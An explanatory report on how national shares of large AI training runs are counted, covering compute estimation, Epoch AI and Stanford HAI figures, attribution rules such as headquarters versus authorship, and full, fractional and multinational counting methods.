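# National shares of large AI training runs and how runs are attributed to countries

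## What is a large training run, and what could give it a nationality?

National shares of large AI training runs measure how much of the world's large-scale AI development belongs to each country. They usually appear as a ranking, with the United States first and China second. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, credits over half of the known large models to the United States and about a quarter to China. Anyone who makes such a ranking must choose a minimum size for models to count and a rule for assigning each model to a country. The rule causes more trouble, because the company behind a model, its researchers and the computers they use can all be in different countries.

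### Training runs and training compute

A modern AI model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Before training, these numbers are close to random and the model produces nonsense. During training, computers run the model on example after example, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and change the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A training run is this whole computation, from its start to the finished model. Its training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations.

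Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or computer. A machine that does 10^15 operations per second performs roughly 10^20 FLOP in a day, by the conversion in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. It would need about three years to reach 10^23 FLOP, the lowest of the size thresholds that matter for country counts. Developers finish sooner because they run thousands of chips at once.

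Many companies do not publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. For language models there is a short rule, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the reasoning behind it. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. The total is 6 FLOP for every parameter and every token:

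training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. (In some newer models only part of the network works on any given token, and then only the active parameters go into the formula.)

A second estimate, based on the hardware, is only about 8 percent lower than the first. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the fields of its database, starts from the 1,720,320 hours of chip time that Meta reported for this model. Each chip could do at most about 312 trillion operations per second, and Epoch assumed that the chips achieved 40 percent of that in practice. Multiplying these figures gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

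Few of today's leading models are so well documented. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts or training data size for several of their most resource-intensive models, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In such cases Epoch AI may infer the compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI therefore gives entries in its database confidence labels. It expects "Confident" entries to be right within a factor of 3, "Likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" ones within a factor of about 30. More than half of the entries have no compute figure.

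### Which models count as large

Large-scale models are those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) introduced this set, which initially had 81 models, and put the cost of reaching the threshold at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Training Llama 2-70B took about eight times the threshold compute.

The threshold is fixed, but training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). As a result, the set now includes models of very different sizes. Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 4,600 times the minimum. In a simple count, it adds one model to the American total, just as an American model that barely qualifies would.

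The European Union's AI Act uses a higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, to identify models that pose "systemic risks". When Epoch AI searched for models of this size in mid-2025, it found 33, plus another 22 that it believed to be smaller but could not confidently rule out. Better estimates alone could therefore change a country's total above 10^25 FLOP by several models.

Notable models are a different kind of set, because Epoch picks them for importance and size is only one way in. The grounds in Epoch AI's *Inclusion* are:

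- more than 5,000 citations (the group's main data page has a lower bar, 1,000)
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, if that is more
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance of a similar order, or a judgement by Epoch's staff that the model matters as much as the others

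The set of notable models includes one of the first neural learning machines, the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, which was minuscule by present standards, but it excludes many large models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP at the time, of which only 156 were notable. A ranking of countries by notable models can therefore differ from one by large-scale models, even if both use the same rule for nationality.

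Frontier models are those that ranked among the largest by training compute when they came out, so the threshold rises as models grow. Epoch AI's pages give different cutoffs for the ranking. The field guide uses the top five, as did the data page in April 2025. The changelog lists a clarification of the criterion on 2 May 2025, and by that September the data page used the top ten. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the documentation overview, also used the top ten in June 2026. The top ten is very probably the current definition, and the field guide seems not to have been updated.

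### Who publishes the country figures

Epoch publishes a count of large-scale models by country. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) draws on Epoch's set of models above 10^23 FLOP. Stanford HAI counts notable models, also from Epoch's database, as it stood on 12 February 2026. Agreement among the three publishers is therefore weak confirmation, because a model that Epoch missed is missing from all three counts.

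It is hard to say how many models Epoch misses. Rahman and colleagues searched in fifteen languages besides English, and they found many models they had not known about through the Chinese search engine Baidu. They could not find models that companies trained but never announced, and they do not know how many of those exist. Stanford HAI also warns that the notable models are hand-picked and not a complete list.

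The publishers assign countries differently. When a developer works in several countries, Epoch AI uses the location of its headquarters. Our World in Data says it counts models by the institutions their researchers belong to. Stanford HAI also uses institutions, and it credits a model to a country if at least one author's institution is there, so the same model can count for more than one country.

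### Six facts that could name a country

An invented example shows how one training run can have ties to six countries. Larkspur, a company headquartered in London and owned by a corporation in New York, wants a model for legal work. Its researchers in London write the paper on the model with two colleagues at a university in Toronto. They download a model that a Chinese company has made freely available and train it further on legal texts. They rent the chips from a Japanese cloud company, which keeps them in a data center in Norway.

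| Fact about the run | Country in this case | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's headquarters | United Kingdom | Who decides how the model is sold, changed or released? |
| Developer's ultimate parent | United States | Who can overrule the developer? |
| Authors' institutions | United Kingdom and Canada | Where are the skills? |
| Location of the data center | Norway | Whose local law reaches the hardware, and whose grid powers it? |
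| Owner of the chips | Japan | Which government could press the supplier to cut off a customer? |
| Origin of the base model | China | Whose earlier work does the model depend on? |

Larkspur's run is British under the headquarters rule and American under the ultimate-parent rule, which uses the company at the top of the ownership chain. It is both British and Canadian under the affiliation rule, which uses the authors' institutions, and Norwegian under the location rule. It is Japanese if classified by the owner of the chips, and Chinese if classified by the base model, the trained model from which Larkspur started. All of these answers are valid, but someone who wants to know where to recruit engineers needs different data from someone who wants to know which government could stop the run.

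The choice between headquarters and ultimate parent can change national counts. DeepMind is a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Rahman and colleagues counted its models as British until April 2023, when it merged with the Google Brain team, and as multinational after that. In their data, the United States had 43 of the 81 large-scale models and the United Kingdom had 6, all from DeepMind. The ultimate-parent rule would move those 6 to the United States, giving it 49 and leaving the United Kingdom with none. The choice still matters for recent models, since the country entry for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google DeepMind model from November 2025, begins with the United Kingdom in a later Epoch AI table.

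The headquarters rule also misses work done in other countries. Epoch AI acknowledges that its rule may underestimate countries that have produced few large models themselves but where international companies have staff and facilities. The affiliation rule may not correct this, because it uses the authors' institutions, which need not be in the countries where the authors live or trained. It also needs an author list, which Epoch AI has for 73 percent of its entries. When a company announces a model in a short post with no named authors, there is little besides the company on which to base an attribution, so the affiliation rule gives much the same result as the headquarters rule.

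Location and ownership of the chips are easy to confuse because both concern hardware. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, separates them in a study of nine large cloud providers with about 70 percent of the global market. It distinguishes three levels: the computing power on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the firms that supply the chips. In the Larkspur case, Norway could act against the building and Japan against the company that runs it. (Export controls and AI laws use their own tests, which draw on some of the same facts.) The supplier of the chips would be a seventh candidate for a run's nationality, but it would not be very informative if "supplier" meant the manufacturer. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so nearly all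 large runs would count as Taiwanese.

Missing data is a more basic obstacle. Epoch AI's database lists a country for 98 percent of its entries, but it is the country of the organisation that developed the model. The database has fields for the type and number of chips, but not for their location or owner. Anyone recounting the published rankings under the location rule would have to find out from other sources where each model was trained.

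The base model is the only candidate that also affects how large the run appears to be. Suppose the Chinese company trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of six. Larkspur then trained the same parameters on 500 billion more tokens, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, just under 5 percent of the total. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in a model's total, so the database would list 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a British company's model.

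Some other counts would leave out Larkspur's model. When Epoch AI projects how many models will pass a given threshold, it counts only new training runs, not further training of existing models. It counts R1 and V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Both are Chinese, so combining them doesn't shift any models between countries. Under the same rule, Larkspur's model and the Chinese model it was trained from would count as one Chinese model.

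## What shares do the published counts give each country?

In Epoch AI's latest country table, which runs to September 2025, China has about 37 percent of large-scale models and the United States has about 33 percent. Among the notable models of 2025, the United States leads with just over half, and China has just under a third. The sentence above Epoch's country table does not match the table's figures, because it repeats a finding from April 2024 that "over half" of the models were American and a quarter were Chinese.

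### Large-scale models

Of the 81 models in the April 2024 set, Rahman and colleagues attributed 43 to the United States (53 percent), 19 to China (23 percent), 6 to the United Kingdom and 10 to other single countries. They classed the remaining 3, which came from cross-border collaborations, as multinational. They left out another 86 models that might have been above the threshold, because the developers had not published enough to confirm it.

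Epoch's later table is much larger and easy to misread. Its values appear to be the edges of a stacked chart, in which each country's band sits on top of the one below it, so a country's own count is its value minus the value of the band below. In the last rows, from about 9 September 2025, the United Kingdom has the highest value, 453, and China the lowest, 169. If the five values were separate counts, they would add up to almost 1,800 models, more than three times as many as Epoch lists above the threshold.

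| Heading | Value in the last row | Value of the band below | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 169 | 0 | 169 | 37% |
| United States | 320 | 169 | 151 | 33% |
| Multinational | 383 | 320 | 63 | 14% |
| Other single countries | 444 | 383 | 61 | 13% |
| United Kingdom | 453 | 444 | 9 | 2% |

China leads the United States by 18 models. The count lists 63 models as multinational, so assigning those to their developers' countries could change the order.

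The statement that the United States has "over half" of the models is wrong even if all 63 multinational models are counted as American. The United States would then have 214 of the 453 models, or 47 percent, and China would still have 37 percent. Rahman and colleagues used almost the same words in 2024, when the figures were right, so Epoch probably kept the sentence when it updated the data. The text above the table also credits the European Union with 45 models and the United Kingdom with 42. The British figure matches neither the 2024 set, which has 6 British models, nor the later table, which has 9. Epoch may have added collaborations with a British partner, but it does not explain the figure.

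The same subtraction for earlier dates shows that China's lead is recent.

| Heading | End of 2022 | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4 | 49 | 107 | 169 |
| United States | 12 | 50 | 109 | 151 |
| Multinational | 15 | 27 | 52 | 63 |
| Other single countries | 8 | 31 | 52 | 61 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 44 | 163 | 329 | 453 |

China caught up with the United States during 2023. The two then stayed within ten models of each other until the spring of 2025, when China pulled ahead. Of the 124 models the table adds in 2025, 62 are Chinese and 42 are American.

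The American share is 53 percent in the April 2024 set and 33 percent in the September 2025 table, but the difference does not measure a decline over those seventeen months. The later table also covers the period before April 2024, and it gives very different numbers for that period than Epoch published at the time.

| Models released by the end of March 2024 | As counted in April 2024 | As counted in the later table | Difference |
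|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43 | 63 | +20 |
| China | 19 | 65 | +46 |
| Multinational | 3 | 33 | +30 |
| Other single countries | 10 | 33 | +23 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 200 | +119 |

With the missing models added, the American share in March 2024 was already about 32 percent, so the whole apparent decline comes from changes to the database. Some of the 119 extra models were probably among the 86 unconfirmed ones until Epoch found a way to estimate their compute, and Epoch presumably had not known about others. Epoch may also have moved some models from a single country to the multinational heading, which would make the American increase look too small. But even if all 30 additional multinational models were American, the United States would have had less than half.

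The database has grown further since September 2025. Malik (2026), in *CPSC 573 Final Project*, a University of Calgary course report that tabulates Epoch's files, found 491 large-scale models in March 2026. Later that year, Epoch AI's field guide gave a count of 521 models possibly above the threshold. Neither total is broken down by country. The increase from 453 to 521 is 68 models, which could in principle reverse China's lead of 18, but if they were divided like the 2025 releases, they would widen it to almost 30.

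### Notable models

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the latest annual AI Index, gives these counts of notable models released in 2025:

| Country or territory | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | 50 |
| China | 30 |
| South Korea | 5 |
| Canada | 1 |
| France | 1 |
| Hong Kong | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 1 |

Other charts in the chapter show 95 notable models for the year, so the American share is about 53 percent and the Chinese share is about 32 percent. These shares are approximate because the country chart covers only selected areas and can count a model twice.

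The web version of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) gives different counts for the same year, with 59 American models and 35 Chinese. Stanford HAI doesn't explain the difference, but it may have used a later copy of the database for the web page or treated models from several countries differently. The ratio is about 1.7 to 1 in both versions, so the choice between them matters little for comparing the two countries.

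A few companies account for much of each total. In 2025, OpenAI released 19 notable models and Google released 12. The Chinese company Alibaba released 11, which was more than a third of China's count. National totals therefore depend partly on how Epoch AI counts related models from the same company. It prefers to list only the version that used the most compute, but it may add other versions that are notable in their own right, so a company that releases many distinct versions in a year can raise its country's count by several models.

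In the database as a whole, which includes models of every size back to 1950, the United States is further ahead. Malik's tables show at least 1,295 entries with only American developers and at least 645 with only Chinese ones, or about 41 and 20 percent of the entries that name a country. (Anyone repeating this count should know that Epoch's files list a country once for each organisation. A model from two American laboratories has "United States of America" twice, and a simple tally treats that as a separate country.)

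### Which other countries have large models?

Our World in Data last updated its chart *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) on 4 September 2026. In August 2026, the chart's data description listed 20 countries and territories: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Australia, Bulgaria, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Israel, Japan, Poland, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

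Apart from the United Kingdom, these smaller producers share the 61 models under "Other" in Epoch's table. The text above the table gives a figure of 45 for the European Union. If all 45 were counted under "Other", only 16 models would be left for South Korea, Japan, Canada, Israel, Russia, the Gulf states and the rest, so the 45 probably also includes collaborations.

Rahman and colleagues counted 18 countries behind their 81 models in April 2024, and at least five of those countries must have taken part only through collaborations. The United States, China and the United Kingdom are three of the 18, and the 10 models that each came from a single other country can add at most 10 more.

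The United Kingdom was the first country with large-scale models. DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017. Epoch's table starts in late 2019 and seems to leave them out, so the British total should perhaps be 11 instead of 9. Either way, the British share has shrunk. In the table, it fell from about 11 percent of models at the end of 2022 to 2 percent in September 2025, with no British models added in 2025.

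That trend partly reflects Epoch's reclassification of Google DeepMind's models as multinational from April 2023. Stanford HAI includes DeepMind's work in Google's 12 notable models of 2025 but credits the United Kingdom with one model in total, so at most one of the 12 can have counted as British.

The smaller countries' positions in the counts of notable models depend on very few releases. LG AI Research, a South Korean company laboratory, released four notable models in 2025, when South Korea's total was five. *Number of notable AI models by select geographic areas, 2024* (Bett, 2025), an infographic based on the previous AI Index, lists three models for France and one each for Canada, Israel and Saudi Arabia. (Another sentence in the article gives France only one, but Stanford HAI's total of three for Europe supports the higher figure.) A year later, France had one, and Israel and Saudi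 Arabia were no longer in the chart. One or two models can move a country several places, so the ranking below China is weak evidence of lasting ability.

Counts for models of all sizes are steadier because they are larger. In Malik's tables, the United Kingdom has 127 entries with a single British developer, followed by South Korea with 59, Canada with 56, France with 43, Germany with 37, Japan with 33, Russia with 27 and Hong Kong with 20. These figures include many small and old models, so they measure AI research activity more than the ability to do large training runs.

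### Why China leads in one count and trails in the other

The different periods the two counts cover cannot explain why their results differ. The large-scale table is cumulative and Stanford HAI's count covers a single year, but China's lead in large-scale models was wider in 2025 alone, 62 to 42, than in the cumulative total.

How the sources classify multinational models cannot explain the difference either. Stanford HAI can credit a collaboration to the United States, whereas Epoch's table lists it under a separate heading. But the table adds only 11 multinational models in 2025. Crediting all of them to the United States would give it 53 large-scale models for the year, still fewer than China's 62.

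The remaining difference comes from selection, because many large Chinese models do not qualify as notable. Epoch's table lists 62 large-scale Chinese models from roughly the first eight months of 2025, but Stanford HAI counted only 30 notable Chinese models in the whole year, so at least 32 of the 62 did not count as notable. (The web version gives 35 notable models, which would lower that minimum to 27.) The United States had 50 notable models in the year and 42 large-scale ones by September, so every large American model could have been notable, although probably not all were.

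Across all countries, most large-scale models fail the notability test. Malik found that the two files had only 157 models in common, about a third of the large-scale set. The cost criterion partly explains this. The highest cost in the files Malik examined was about $388 million, which puts the 1 percent threshold at about $3.9 million. A model just above 10^23 FLOP costs far less than that, so it has to qualify in some other way. According to an Epoch article copied on Longterm Wiki, models with less compute are less likely to meet the notability criteria, and their developers are less likely to document them publicly.

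Many Chinese large-scale models are probably of this modest size, though the evidence is indirect. In the April 2024 set, 12 of the 19 Chinese models were downloadable, and 86 percent of all downloadable models were trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, which is ten times the threshold.

The large-scale set is also filtered, probably to the disadvantage of the United States. Epoch includes a model in its country table only if it knows or can estimate the training compute, and most entries in its database lack a compute figure. Compute is easier to estimate for downloadable models, because anyone can inspect the files and count the parameters. In April 2024, 63 percent of the Chinese large-scale models were downloadable, compared with 42 percent of the others. Several leading American developers no longer disclose such details, so an American model can be famous enough for the notable set but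 missing from the large-scale one. In April 2024, this was true of Claude 3, from the American company Anthropic, and Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

The size of this second filter's effect is unclear. When Rahman and colleagues added their 86 unconfirmed models, the ranking of developers stayed broadly similar. Anthropic and Alibaba both moved up, so the missing models did not clearly favour either country. Disclosure by American companies has worsened since then. If no Chinese models were missing, twenty unlisted American models would cancel China's lead for 2025.

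Selection by notability therefore causes some of the difference, and missing compute figures may well add to it. Despite its gaps, the large-scale count is the better guide to how widely a country's developers can carry out large training runs, while the notable count is more useful for judging whose models attract attention and set records.

### How revisions create false trends

Epoch keeps adding older models to its database, so the count for a given year can rise long after the year has ended. Comparing counts from two editions of the AI Index can therefore be very misleading.

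Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025) counted 40 American and 15 Chinese notable models for 2024. The 2026 edition counted 50 and 30 for 2025. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compared the Chinese figures and reported that China's count had doubled, while America's "grew more modestly". But the 2026 edition states that releases fell in all major geographic areas in 2025.

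These claims conflict because the 2024 figures had since changed. If China's count fell to 30 in 2025, its revised count for 2024 must be at least 31, more than twice the original 15. By the same reasoning, the American count for 2024 must have risen from 40 to at least 51.

The totals confirm that the count for 2024 was revised up by more than half. The country figures that Stanford HAI and Bett gave for that year add up to 61 models. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), from the same edition, counted 55 models from industry, which also points to a total of about 60 because industry produces about nine in ten notable models. The 2026 edition shows 98 models for 2024.

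Chinese output may have grown, but the press comparison of 15 and 30 is not enough to establish this, because Epoch may have become better at finding Chinese models. Both figures are early counts, each published a few months after the year had ended, so comparing them would be fair if Epoch had searched equally well both times.

Stanford HAI's statement that releases fell is also uncertain. The total fell by three models, from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, but the 2024 count had gained more than 30 models during an extra year of revision. If the 2025 count gained even a small fraction of that number, the decline would become an increase.

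A year earlier, the AI Index seems to have similarly raised its Chinese count for 2023. Fudan University's summary of the Index gives 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023, then 40 and 15 for 2024. But according to Bett, the 2025 edition reported that all major areas, including China, released fewer notable models in 2024 than in 2023. That is possible only if the Chinese count for 2023 had by then risen above 15.

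Counts for the latest year tend to look low because Epoch needs time to find and assess new models. It aims to add the most prominent ones within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Some criteria also take time to meet, since few papers collect thousands of citations in their first year.

So far, revisions have raised the Chinese counts more than the American ones. For large-scale models released by March 2024, the Chinese count more than tripled, while the American count grew by about half. For the notable models of 2024, the Chinese count at least doubled. If at least 31 of the 98 models were Chinese, at most 67 were American, ignoring models that count for both countries. That is less than 1.7 times the original American count of 40. New counts are therefore likely to understate China's share, at least until Epoch's coverage of Chinese models stops improving.

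Comparisons between years should use figures from a single copy of the database, as those within Stanford HAI's 2026 edition do. Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that yearly totals may not match those in its previous report. Epoch AI's *Changelog* can't be used to trace the differences because it records changes to the documentation, not the addition of models. Using a single copy removes the error in the comparison between 15 and 30, but the most recent year will still be less complete than earlier years.

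## How is a model counted when its developers are in several countries?

A model whose developers are in two countries can count as one model for each country, as half a model for each, or for neither. The choice may decide which country comes first. In Epoch AI's table of large-scale models, China is 18 models ahead of the United States, but 63 others are multinational and count for no country. Most of those 63 probably have an American developer, so counting them for every country involved would put the United States ahead. The British total varies even more with the counting method, from about 9 to 42, mainly because of Google DeepMind.

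### Three counting methods

Let N be the number of models in a data set. For any one country, let S be the number of models that come from that country alone, and M the number that it shares with other countries. If n is the number of countries behind a shared model, the country's share is:

full counting: (S + M) / N

fractional counting: (S + the sum of 1/n over its shared models) / N

multinational category: S / N

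Under full counting, countries' shares add up to more than 100 percent if any model is shared. Under fractional counting, they add up to 100 percent. With a multinational category, they add up to 100 percent only if that category is given its own share. Since every shared model has at least two countries, a country's fractional count is at most the number of models it developed alone plus half the number it shares with other countries.

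The way jointly developed models are counted can change the ranking of countries, even with only five models. Suppose Chinese developers made two, American developers made one, and American and British developers jointly made the other two.

| Method | China | United States | United Kingdom | Multinational | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 2 (40%) | 3 (60%) | 2 (40%) | none | 140% |
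| Fractional counting | 2 (40%) | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) | none | 100% |
| Multinational category | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) | 0 (0%) | 2 (40%) | 100% |

The United States leads China under full counting, ties with it under fractional counting and trails it when shared models go in a separate multinational category. China has two models in every row because neither has developers in another country. The United Kingdom ties with China in the first row and has no models in the last.

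Fractional counting can also divide a model by country, by organisation or by author. If three American laboratories and one British laboratory had made each of the shared models, dividing by organisation would give the United States three quarters of each. Its total would then be 2.5 models, and it would lead China after all.

Researchers who count scientific papers by country have long faced the same choice. Gauffriau and Larsen stated their conclusion in the title of a 2005 paper, *Counting methods are decisive for rankings based on publication and citation studies*. Full counting favours countries whose researchers often work with foreign partners, because each joint paper adds one to the total of every country involved. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, recommended fractional counting for comparing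 countries, mainly because full counting gives extra weight to papers with many partners, and so to fields where collaboration is common.

A multinational category has the opposite bias. It favours countries whose developers work alone, because a model that a laboratory develops with a foreign partner is left out of its country's count.

Fractional counting has another advantage when countries form a group, such as the European Union. If French and German developers make a model together, France and Germany get half a model each, which correctly adds up to one for the EU. Under full counting they get one each, so adding up the members gives the EU two models. If the model is put in a multinational category, neither country gets anything, although the whole model comes from the EU. *Publication, cooperation and productivity measures in scientific research* (Gauffriau et al., 2007) calls a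 method additive if the members' scores always sum to the group's score, so full counting is not additive.

Fractional counting is harder to justify for AI models than for scientific papers, which usually give an address for each author. Many multinational models come from a single company that has offices in several countries and rarely discloses how much of the work each office did. Dividing such a model equally among those countries is therefore only a convention.

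### Which method does each publisher use?

In its chart, Epoch AI counts a model toward a country if all of its developers are there. If the developers are in different countries, Epoch AI puts the model in a multinational category.

"Multinational" has a different meaning in the database behind the chart. There it marks organisations associated with several countries, according to Epoch AI's field guide, so a model can have this mark even if one company made it alone. The chart's written rule covers that case only in a note on limitations, which assigns international organisations to the country of their headquarters.

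Epoch AI used yet another rule to compare compute growth in China and elsewhere. It labelled a model "Developed in China" if at least one of its developers had its headquarters there. In a snapshot from January 2025, 485 of 2,233 models, or about 22 percent, had this label. The rule is full counting for China only, because a model by a Chinese and an American laboratory is counted in the Chinese group but not in the group for the rest of the world.

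The AI Index uses full counting, since one author's institution is enough to credit a country. Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that double counting can occur, but the figures show little sign of it. The seven countries and territories in the chart for 2025 have 89 models between them, while other charts show 95 models for the year. Under full counting, the country totals should add up to more than the number of models if there are many international collaborations. The chart leaves out some countries, so this is only a hint, but at most one Google DeepMind model counted as British in 2025, which also suggests little double counting. If the AI Index had applied its rule to everyone in DeepMind's London office, the British total would almost certainly be higher.

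Our World in Data describes its chart in two conflicting ways. The short description refers to the "primary organization" with which a model's authors are affiliated, which suggests that each model counts for one country. The note on data processing describes full counting, in which a model with authors at several institutions can count for several countries. The chart fits neither description, because it lists "Multinational" alongside the countries.

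A reader can test which rule a data set really follows by adding up all the entries and comparing the sum with the number of models. If they match, each model has one heading. If the sum is higher, some models count more than once. (Our World in Data's chart has an entry for "All large-scale AI systems", which makes the test easy.)

### Does the United States overtake China?

Epoch AI's table does not list the countries behind the 63 multinational models, so the table alone gives only lower and upper bounds on each country's share of the 453 models.

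| Method | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational category | 151 (33%) | 169 (37%) |
| Fractional counting | 151 to 182.5 (33–40%) | 169 to 200.5 (37–44%) |
| Full counting | 151 to 214 (33–47%) | 169 to 232 (37–51%) |

The upper bounds assume that a country took part in all 63 multinational models. Models that involve both the United States and China don't change the gap between them, because they add the same amount to each country's total. Suppose each of the 63 involves exactly one of the two. Under full counting, the United States would need 41 of them to take the lead. Under fractional counting it would need 50, because a two-country model closes the gap by only half as much.

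*Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch's database that runs to March 2025, makes it possible to narrow the range. It lists models one by one with their country tags. Among its 108 largest models, 10 have more than one tag:

- Six are Google DeepMind models from the Gemini and Gemma families, with tags for the United States, the United Kingdom and "Multinational".
- PaLM and FLAN 137B, from Google Research, have tags for the United States and "Multinational".
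- Phi-4, from Microsoft Research, has tags for the United States and the United Kingdom.
- SenseChat, from the Chinese company SenseTime, has tags for Hong Kong and China.

Nine of the ten involve the United States and one involves China. If the 63 multinational models had the same mix, about 57 of them would be partly American and about 6 partly Chinese. Full counting would then give the United States 208 models (46 percent) and China 175 (39 percent). Fractional counting would give them 179.5 and 172.

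The American lead under full counting looks fairly safe, because the United States needs only 41 of the 63. The lead under fractional counting is too small to rely on. The sample of ten models is small, and it probably overrepresents Google DeepMind because all ten are large. Collaborations on smaller models may well have more Chinese partners.

The same 108 models show how much each country's total depends on the method. In the fractional row, PaLM and FLAN each count as half American, as if each had one unnamed partner country.

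| Method | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational category | 46 | 37 | 1 |
| Fractional counting | 50.5 | 37.5 | 4.5 |
| Full counting | 55 | 38 | 8 |

The United States leads in every row, but the list covers only the largest models. China's total barely changes, while the American total rises by a fifth and the British total grows eightfold. Chinese developers mostly work alone or with other Chinese organisations, so China's total is highest relative to the others when models shared between countries are credited to none of them.

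Three of the 108 models have no country tag. They are the SEA-LION models from AI Singapore, a national research programme. Any method that relies on the tags leaves them out of Singapore's total.

### Google DeepMind and the British count

Google DeepMind is based in London, its parent company is in California, and it has large teams in both the UK and the US. Rahman and colleagues counted its models from before the April 2023 merger with Google Brain as British and later ones as multinational.

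This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's note on limitations. If an international organisation belongs to the country of its headquarters, Google DeepMind's models should be British, or American if the organisation is Google as a whole. Epoch counted them as neither. Its solution reasonably describes how the company works, but it excludes all of Google DeepMind's later models from the British count, even though DeepMind's researchers had not left London.

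The merger also explains only part of the multinational category. The later table already had about 17 multinational models by April 2023, and none of them can be from Google DeepMind. Rahman and colleagues had found three multinational models, but two were from Google DeepMind, so only one was from before the merger.

Epoch seems to have reclassified some of Google's older work since. *Compute-intensive models* tags PaLM (2022) and FLAN 137B (2021) as "Multinational". The first multinational model in the later table is dated late January 2020, when Google announced its chatbot Meena. If all 17 early models were Google's and Epoch counted them as American, the United States would have 168 models, one fewer than China.

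A model's country can depend on which Google name the database lists it under. Epoch AI treats Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as different organisations. PaLM is listed under Google Research, so it has a "Multinational" tag. Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM are versions of PaLM that Google trained further, but they are listed under Google, so *Compute-intensive models* gives them only an American tag. PaLM 2 also has only an American tag, although Google released it in May 2023, a few weeks after announcing the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind.

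Epoch AI reports 42 British models in its text but 9 in its table. Multinational models could explain the gap if 33 of the 63 had a British developer.

That is plausible, since about 46 of the 63 models came out after the merger, and 33 of those could be from Google DeepMind. Seven of the ten models with several country tags in *Compute-intensive models* have a British one, and the same proportion of 63 would be about 44, which is also more than 33. The figure of 42 therefore probably includes every model with a British tag, while the table's 9 includes only models that are British alone. Epoch does not confirm this, and other figures in the same text are out of date, so the 42 may come from another version of the database.

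If 42 is the full count, the other rules give roughly these totals:

| Rule | British models | Share of 453 |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate parent | 4 | 1% |
| Multinational category | 9 | 2% |
| Fractional counting | 25.5 | 6% |
| Full counting | 42 | 9% |
| Headquarters, with Google DeepMind in London | up to 42 | up to 9% |

The ultimate-parent figure is correct only if DeepMind made all five British models in the table from before the merger. The fractional figure is correct only if each of the 33 shared models has one partner country. The headquarters rule gives 42 only if all 33 came from Google DeepMind, because a model from Microsoft Research would be counted as American.

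Full counting and the headquarters rule can give the United Kingdom the same total, but only full counting also counts Google DeepMind's models for the United States. Under the headquarters rule, the United States gets nothing for Gemini, one of the best-known model families of an American company. Few people would accept that as a description of who leads in AI. The ultimate-parent rule has the opposite problem, since it gives the United Kingdom nothing for a laboratory that has trained large models in London since 2017.

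For most purposes, the British total is best described as about 9 models from the United Kingdom alone and about 33 more that it shares with other countries. The same two numbers for the United States and China would settle most of the uncertainty about which ranks higher, and Epoch could calculate them from the tags it already has.

### What counts as European?

"Europe" can mean the EU or the continent, and the main difference between the two is the United Kingdom. Stanford HAI counts two notable models for Europe in 2025. France and the United Kingdom have one each, so the European total almost certainly includes the United Kingdom, which leaves the EU with one.

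How multinational models are counted matters more among large-scale models. The text above Epoch AI's table gives the EU 45 models and the United Kingdom 42. If no model involves both, together they have 87 of the 453, or 19 percent. If models with partners in several countries go into a separate multinational category, the United Kingdom's count falls to 9 and the EU's is at most 45, so together they have at most 54, or 12 percent.

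In January 2026, Our World in Data listed Finland, France and Germany as the only EU members with large-scale models. It also listed the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Russia, so a total for the whole continent would cover six countries instead of the EU's three.

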